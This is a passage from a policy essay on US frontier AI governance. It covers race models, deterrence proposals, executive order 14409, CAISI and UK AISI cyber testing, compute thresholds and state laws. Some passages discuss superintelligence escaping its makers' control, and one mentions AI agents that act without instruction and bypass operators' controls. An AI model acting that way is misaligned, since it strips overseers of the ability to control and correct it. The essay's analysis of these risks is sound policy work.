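But in the model, teams get their leads by luck. A country has to work for its lead, and its effort may spur its rival to work just as hard, leaving the gap unchanged. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, because in the version of the model where teams know only their own capability, the size of the lead doesn't affect the level of safety they choose. A lead can also shrink. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky" because rivals rapidly copy it.

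Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also object to the political assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires China not to start a war while the United States pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing intolerable harm to the United States. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they find that the current administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend. The administration's Action Plan does, however, recommend research on controlling AI.

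The same arithmetic is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone. If team A, in the first example, raised its safety from 0.3 to 0.5, B would win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 70 percent to slightly more than 80. A leader can slow down for safety only as far as its lead allows. But if B, the team behind, dropped out and A could be sure of it, A could take every precaution. B would lose nothing with enmity at 1, and with enmity at 0.5 its expected score would rise from 0.3 to 0.5.

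Not all real safety measures slow development, however. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Beijing regulated AI and Chinese AI companies then grew rapidly. This is evidence against the idea that any regulation makes a country fall behind, though it does not show that the rules helped.

A government can also fund research that lets developers take precautions with less loss of speed. In the model, halving how much each unit of safety slows every team has the same effect as doubling µ. For two teams with full knowledge of each other and an enmity of 1, this change reduces the average chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. Rendall and colleagues think that joint American and Chinese safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, and that it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know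 how to control it. This seems the most practical of the critics' proposals, because a leader can share such research without giving up its lead.

### How talk of a race can start one

The model treats enmity as fixed, but politicians and companies can increase it by the way they talk. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early case for taking race rhetoric seriously, considering its risks alongside those of an actual race, which include an incentive to cut corners. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw some basis for the rhetoric, since industry laboratories were competing for a limited pool of researchers, and China and other states had announced ambitions for leadership. But rhetoric can do harm even before a race exists. A government that hears a rival promise to dominate it has reason to prepare for a contest, and its preparations then seem to confirm what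 the rival feared.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), disputing that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. He wrote that the story of China's race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He called the story dangerous partly because, if American leaders act on it, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to race.

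Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors on a later study, gives examples of who has spread the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the government on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

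*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that framing AI as an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. Politicians in both parties use this framing. At a Senate hearing the paper cites, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

This evidence shows that companies had a motive to exaggerate, but the claim could still be true. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said that they want to build AGI, even though China's main national plan for AI concentrates on putting the technology to use across industry. It is harder to show that American rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour, and the best evidence in Transformer's article is only one person's account. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's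 opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, which is the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh describes.

A further obstacle to cooperation is that governments that all endorse "AI safety" may mean quite different things by it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order 14110, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They identified terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" and "reliability". In the European texts, it was linked to "health". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was linked to "stability".

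The study is a poor guide to the language of Trump's recent orders, since its period ended in 2025 and Trump has revoked the one American order it gives as an example. But it complicates the case against racing, because Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry alone cannot explain why the three systems of rules differ, so dropping the language of a race would not by itself bring agreement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese government and company documents by the risks and policies they discuss, to find areas for cooperation. Guo and Zhang's result matters for such projects because two documents can share a label but address different concerns.

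### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assumed, as people who want to race do, that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argued that these premises are the reason not to race. One proposal they had in mind was the 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

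The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before it was finished. They consider three reasons China might not attack, and reject each of them. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race it. The project might stay secret, but it would need too much power, equipment and staff to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, but protecting the research from spies gives China more reason to use force.

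The second danger is losing control of the AI. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But sudden progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may fail on a much more capable system. The third danger is that a project meant to defend democracy could give a handful of people the means to end it, because anyone who commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over fellow citizens.

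Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose a state gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. If racing alone is worth 9 points, that chance must be more than one in two. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the state does better by racing however likely its rival is to hold back. Much of the disagreement is about how much racing alone is worth.

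Even a government that fears superintelligence might build it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own system would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China would build superintelligence if the United States did not. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing raises that chance, because it makes the opponent more likely to race.

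Verification is the weakest part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use similar chips and data centres for both. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make any limit harder to enforce.

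The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence, and the Action Plan mostly describes that kind of lead, with American chips and models in use around the world. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Trump sounds less sure of the difference. In September 2026 he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a premise that Katzke and Futerman use to argue against the race.

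### Deterrence instead of dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that rivalry will continue but rejects a dash for dominance. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. Wang's involvement is surprising because in January 2025, according to Transformer, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump "America Must Win the AI War".

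The three want the United States to stay competitive in AI and to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists. For superintelligence, they propose a version of nuclear deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seemed about to use AI to gain control over the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Because each government would expect this, none would try to gain such control. Rivals would impose the penalty themselves, so the arrangement would need no treaty or court. The three fear that without some such restraint, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

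Katzke and Futerman describe almost the same threat, but as a reason a race could end in war. The threat prevents a race only if each side can see what the other is building, knows roughly what would provoke an attack and believes that the attack would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt much of this, because nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, and cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over data centres that seem to be doing harmless work, though they think a government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the huge reward for being first would tempt each side to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could.

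Deterrence also conflicts with the Action Plan's call for data centres that can withstand attack. Better security would help protect the United States' lead by making American models harder to steal. But if both countries secured their data centres against sabotage, neither could restrain the other by threatening it.

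## The case for voluntary cooperation between government and developers

Whether the aim is to win a race with China or to avoid one, officials need to know what the newest models can do, and a few companies hold most of that knowledge. Supporters of voluntary cooperation think officials will learn more, and sooner, by asking for it than by demanding it by law. In Trump's administration, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, have backed this approach. Past examples include the promises that companies made to Biden in 2023 and the accord of September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates for their first controls.

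The argument starts from the premise that government and developers each have resources the other lacks. Developers have the engineers, the computing power and the unreleased models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has nothing like the same staff or computing power (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Natasha Crampton, who is in charge of responsible AI at Microsoft, said that the company tests its own models regularly but that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise". For example, an official with a security clearance may know which software flaws foreign spies are using, information that a company's engineers usually lack.

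Supporters also expect written rules to become outdated. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model once its training passed a set amount of computation, but that amount does not show whether the model can hack a bank's computer systems. Officials can revise a test or an agreement in weeks, while Congress may take years to amend a statute.

Finally, cooperation is supposed to give the government early access without delaying a release. If a developer lets officials in before launch, they can run their tests alongside its own, and nobody has to wait for a permit. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, support a voluntary process but admit that a company that takes part may ship later than one that doesn't. They think the threat of AI-driven cyberattacks justifies the delay. They also doubt that the government would leave companies alone without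 an agreed process, because officials would seek access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case.

### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company withheld the model from the public but shared it with about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It also briefed senior officials on what the model could do. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power. Supporters of cooperation can point out that Anthropic held back the model and briefed officials voluntarily, though these precautions depended on one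 company choosing to be careful.

Cairncross's office met technology companies and trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a tougher idea, requiring the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The milder draft order that followed in May invited developers to give the government up to 90 days of access to their strongest models before release. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

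The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a phone call that morning in which David Sacks, by then a former adviser, reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American developers. Another explanation, from some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), was that several chief executives could not attend.

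Trump was under pressure from the other side too. Days before the ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory. Trump signed order 14409 on 2 June. Its text is nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. BGR found two notable differences: the 90 days had become 30, and the framework's drafters must also consult the secretary of commerce.

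The shorter window would give officials fewer models to review at once but less time for each. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, has pointed out that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. If developers submitted models at that rate and officials used the whole window, they would be reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

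The order counts the 30-day window back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If those partners have the model for a month before the public does, officials could see it two months before the public launch.

### What the order commands and what it invites

Order 14409 mixes commands with invitations, so who must act, by when, and what happens if they don't varies with almost every clause. Trump or any later president can withdraw the whole order at any time. The table follows the text that the White House sent to the Federal Register.

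| Provision | Who must act | Wording | Deadline or measure | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b): military and intelligence systems | Committee on National Security Systems; secretary of war | "shall prioritize" cyber defence | 30 days, with no measure of success | The president can reprimand or dismiss officials |
| 2(c): civilian systems | Secretary of homeland security | "shall release" directives | 30 days | As above |
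| 2(d): clearinghouse | Treasury secretary | "shall form" it | 30 days | As above |
| 3(a): benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and homeland security officials | "shall" develop and maintain them | 60 days, with a classified result | As above |
| 3(b): framework | The same officials | "shall" design it | 60 days | As above |
| 3(b): use of the framework | Nobody; developers may choose to | "would be able to" | None | Nothing under the order |
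| 4: computer crime | Attorney general | "shall prioritize" enforcement | None | The president can reprimand or dismiss the official |

The commands in sections 2(a) and 2(b) are weaker than they sound. The Committee on National Security Systems is an interagency body for systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons (House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager*, 2026). Trump told it and the Pentagon to take "appropriate and expeditious action", and almost any activity would qualify.

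Section 2(c) has more force because it requires Binding Operational Directives. These are compulsory security instructions that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues to civilian federal agencies. A typical one might give agencies three weeks to repair a known flaw. The power to issue them comes from a statute, so a directive would survive the repeal of order 14409 unless officials also withdrew the directive. The directives bind only agencies. The order imposes no duties on rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but offers them tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

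The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in section 2(d) is a joint effort to find and repair weaknesses in software. Its tasks are to keep companies and agencies from interfering with each other's scans for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs go out first. Companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that members could receive valuable warnings, but that a court might later order them to hand over what they had shared. A 2015 statute on sharing cybersecurity information may protect them if they stay within its limits. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it unclear why Trump put the Treasury in charge, and suggested that Bessent's influence over AI policy might explain it. The White House has since launched Gold Eagle, which coordinates cyber defence and uses AI to find vulnerabilities. The Next Web describes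 the framework in section 3 as its companion.

Under section 3, the process for a frontier model has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and defends military networks, decides by comparing the model with a classified threshold. Before deciding, the director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
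3. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The terms must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

A developer that doesn't join the framework does not violate the order. But Ropes & Gray thinks that if most large companies join, the framework could become the standard expected of everyone, and companies that stay out could face informal pressure and reputational damage.

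The threshold measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a pathogen. That gap is more than theoretical. In September, Anthropic reported shutting down several efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order also has no test for whether a model obeys its developer. The threshold could still catch some models that pose these other risks, but only because a highly capable model may well be good at hacking too.

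Section 3(c) addresses the fear of licensing by barring any reading of section 3 that would authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. But it limits only section 3, not the government's powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to DW. The episode made the promise in section 3(c) seem empty to critics who fear political misuse of such powers.

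Two provisions near the end affect people outside the government. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This creates no new offence, since the criminal statutes listed there already applied to everyone. Section 5(c), the usual clause denying any enforceable right, matters more here than in most orders because so much of the process is secret. If the NSA wrongly classed a model as covered, its developer could not rely on the order to sue.

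### Testing by agreement

The order added to an existing system of voluntary testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the body that is now CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Action Plan. Meta still had not joined on 24 June, when the White House urged it to do so, as Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

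The agreements let CAISI test a model before its release and keep studying it afterwards. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. If an ordinary version refused to write malicious code, testers would not learn whether it could. Experts from other agencies can join in, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased.

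This is good evidence that companies will give officials access to their models without being legally required to, but it is less clear what the access achieves. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a bad result can release the model anyway, and there is no public list of the evaluations that changed a product. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over real outcomes.

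CAISI's published reports give a better idea of its methods, although the best-known recent ones are about Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones. For a later report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two used questions that CAISI or the benchmark's makers had not made public, so that a model could not have learned the answers in training. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind leading American models. It was more cost-efficient than a cheap American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

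The most detailed recent example of CAISI's cyber testing is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two bodies published their results on 23 July.

One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Starting from a known flaw, a model tries to build a working attack, in stages that range from causing a crash to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall but never reached the last stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on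 average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was also based on a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. It was clearer that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks when the testers asked.

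The study supports the case for cooperation in two ways. The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have them on, so the institutes must have had access that ordinary customers lack. The results also show how quickly a test can lose its value. Until recently, only a few exceptional models could complete the network attack, and a law that used it as a threshold would already need revision. However, the framework in order 14409 would probably miss models like Kimi K3, since a Chinese company has little reason to show its unreleased work to the NSA.

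CAISI's position in the government is insecure. It has no statute of its own, and the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter for publication to resume (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Kimi K3 study came out three weeks later, so the halt was not total. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) was still asking the Commerce Department to explain the halt and the reported removal of Burns's successor, Chris Fall. Voluntary testing depends on the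 government's willingness as well as the companies', and no law requires CAISI to test a model or disclose its findings.

### How CAISI and the NSA divide the work

CAISI and the NSA now have overlapping jobs. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using secret tests of cyber capability. CAISI tests models under its own agreements for a wider set of dangers, including biological and chemical weapons. The Commerce Department has named CAISI the industry's main contact for testing, but order 14409 gives the department only a right to be consulted, through the director of NIST. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believe the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

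There is a case for choosing the NSA, which knows a great deal about how real attacks work and can test models against secrets it could not share with a civilian office. But Ropes & Gray warn that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency, and that their governments may object.

The agencies have worked together on at least one project. On 16 October, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for developers, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices address AI agents that take significant actions without instruction and bypass their operators' controls. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points, and should be able to shut them down quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue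 AI Incident Response Practices* notes that NIST held a workshop on the subject in May, so the guidance took about five months, a pace few legislatures could match. The practices also cover a danger that the NSA's threshold leaves out, but like the framework, they are voluntary.

### What happened after the deadline

The 60-day deadline for the benchmark and the framework passed on Saturday 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, as the Croatian news site tportal reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

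Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Those present included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House announced no agreements afterwards. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies in the process. Companies that were not invited did not know what was in it, and it was unclear whether an allied government could become a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

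By its own account, the White House has therefore met its deadline, but nobody outside the process can confirm this. Outsiders also can't confirm which companies have joined. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, but a company can attend meetings and read the rules without submitting a model. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose which models were reviewed or what the results were.

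The best-documented submission is OpenAI's. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". His account is encouraging for supporters of the framework, but OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the government.

The claim that cooperation does not slow releases is harder to defend for an earlier OpenAI model. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to postpone a general release. Altman announced the change as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay was short, at about 12 days, and OpenAI agreed to it. But the Commerce Department had restricted a competitor's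 models two weeks before OpenAI agreed, so the company had reason to think that refusing might have consequences. The journalist Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the wait for approval as a sign that the whole industry now needed the government's permission.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

If the NSA sets its threshold too high, a dangerous model passes without review, and if it sets it too low, harmless models go through unnecessary tests that leave officials less time for the others. Outsiders cannot detect either mistake while the threshold and the results are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch an error. Developers may also not know in advance whether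 a model will count as covered. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank usually suspicious of regulation, objects to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" on similar grounds.

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that a published benchmark could show attackers which skills the NSA fears most, and that a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. CAISI keeps some of its own test questions private for a related reason. The order also allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so the companies that need the information may get it.

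The reply is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Trump's order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the rules on confidentiality, the choice of trusted partners or the names of the companies that join. When Axios asked about this, an official said the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the White House would withhold these details. The Kimi K3 study shows that a government can publish scores and describe its methods without giving attackers a usable exploit.

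The government could also allow outside checks without publishing the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the government and take no money from AI developers, act as independent assessors. The agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add expense and take time from a window of only 30 days. The federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would take less time. A hospital network or a power company could then find out whether it qualifies for early access to a model that might expose flaws in its systems.

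## The case for binding law

A developer can leave the voluntary framework in order 14409 whenever staying in it becomes expensive. Supporters of binding law expect developers to leave when testing matters most. If one company skips a month of tests to launch first, its untested model goes on sale, and its competitors can either keep their own promises and lose customers or skip the tests too. A statute can give every developer the same duty and penalize those who violate it. It also survives a change of president, because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

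Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee because people understand less about why they act as they do. If she is right, inspectors who start later will have a harder job.

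The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman helps explain why a rule should cover everyone. In the example with enmity at 1, team A (capability 0.8) had to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead of team B (capability 0.5). Suppose a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for both teams. B's best possible score is now 0, so A can raise its safety to 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 70 to 20 percent. A chooses to go well beyond the legal minimum because B can no longer compete by cutting its safety below 0.5. But this works only if inspectors can measure safety and the law reaches every team, and the US has little power to enforce its law on a developer that works and sells only in China.

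### Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden's order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, is the nearest a president has come to binding frontier developers by directive. Most of it instructed agencies. Section 4.2, however, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require continuing reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a general model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

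- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and the steps taken to reduce the dangers. The tests covered biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication, among other things.

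Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. Developers could release a model without passing any test or getting the government's approval.

Biden relied on the authority of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information from companies to assess whether industry can support national defence. Wilfully refusing to provide it is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term could worry its executives. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports, including safety-test results.

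### What 10²⁶ operations means

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An operation is one simple calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for the training of a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

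Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, 25,000 chips would need about four months. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold.

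The threshold is easy to check, and developers know before training starts whether they will cross it. But the amount of computing used is only a rough guide to a model's ability. A developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations could fall outside the rule, even though the model would be no safer.

### Whether Biden stretched the act

Critics objected that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply a war, to supervise commercial software. He had declared no emergency over AI, and the duty applied even to companies that sold nothing to the armed forces. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to let the executive find large new powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of vast economic and political importance.

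Defenders could reply that the act's power to collect information does not depend on an emergency. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that matter to defence, and the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A duty to report is also much milder than Truman's seizure of the steel mills. No court decided the question. The reply is convincing for a survey of who is training which models, but less so for a permanent duty to hand over safety test results, which looks more like regulation.

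The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024, more than ten months after order 14110. Developers above the threshold would have reported every quarter on training they had done or planned for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to impose the duty again, but companies would still know that it might last only until the next inauguration.

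### Duties that already bind developers

State legislators have since imposed some of the duties that Biden's order could not make permanent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds safety audits, and in October 2026 California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

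These laws weaken the claim that only Congress can bind developers. But each depends on one state's officials, and Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The laws have also given some developers a reason to want a federal statute. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, praises the three states for moving towards a common baseline. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states work out the rules, Congress adopts them for the whole country, and the federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks.

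### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the federal half of that plan. According to Khan (2026), the company published it in early June 2026, the same week that Trump issued order 14409 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to make developers test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect model weights and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit.

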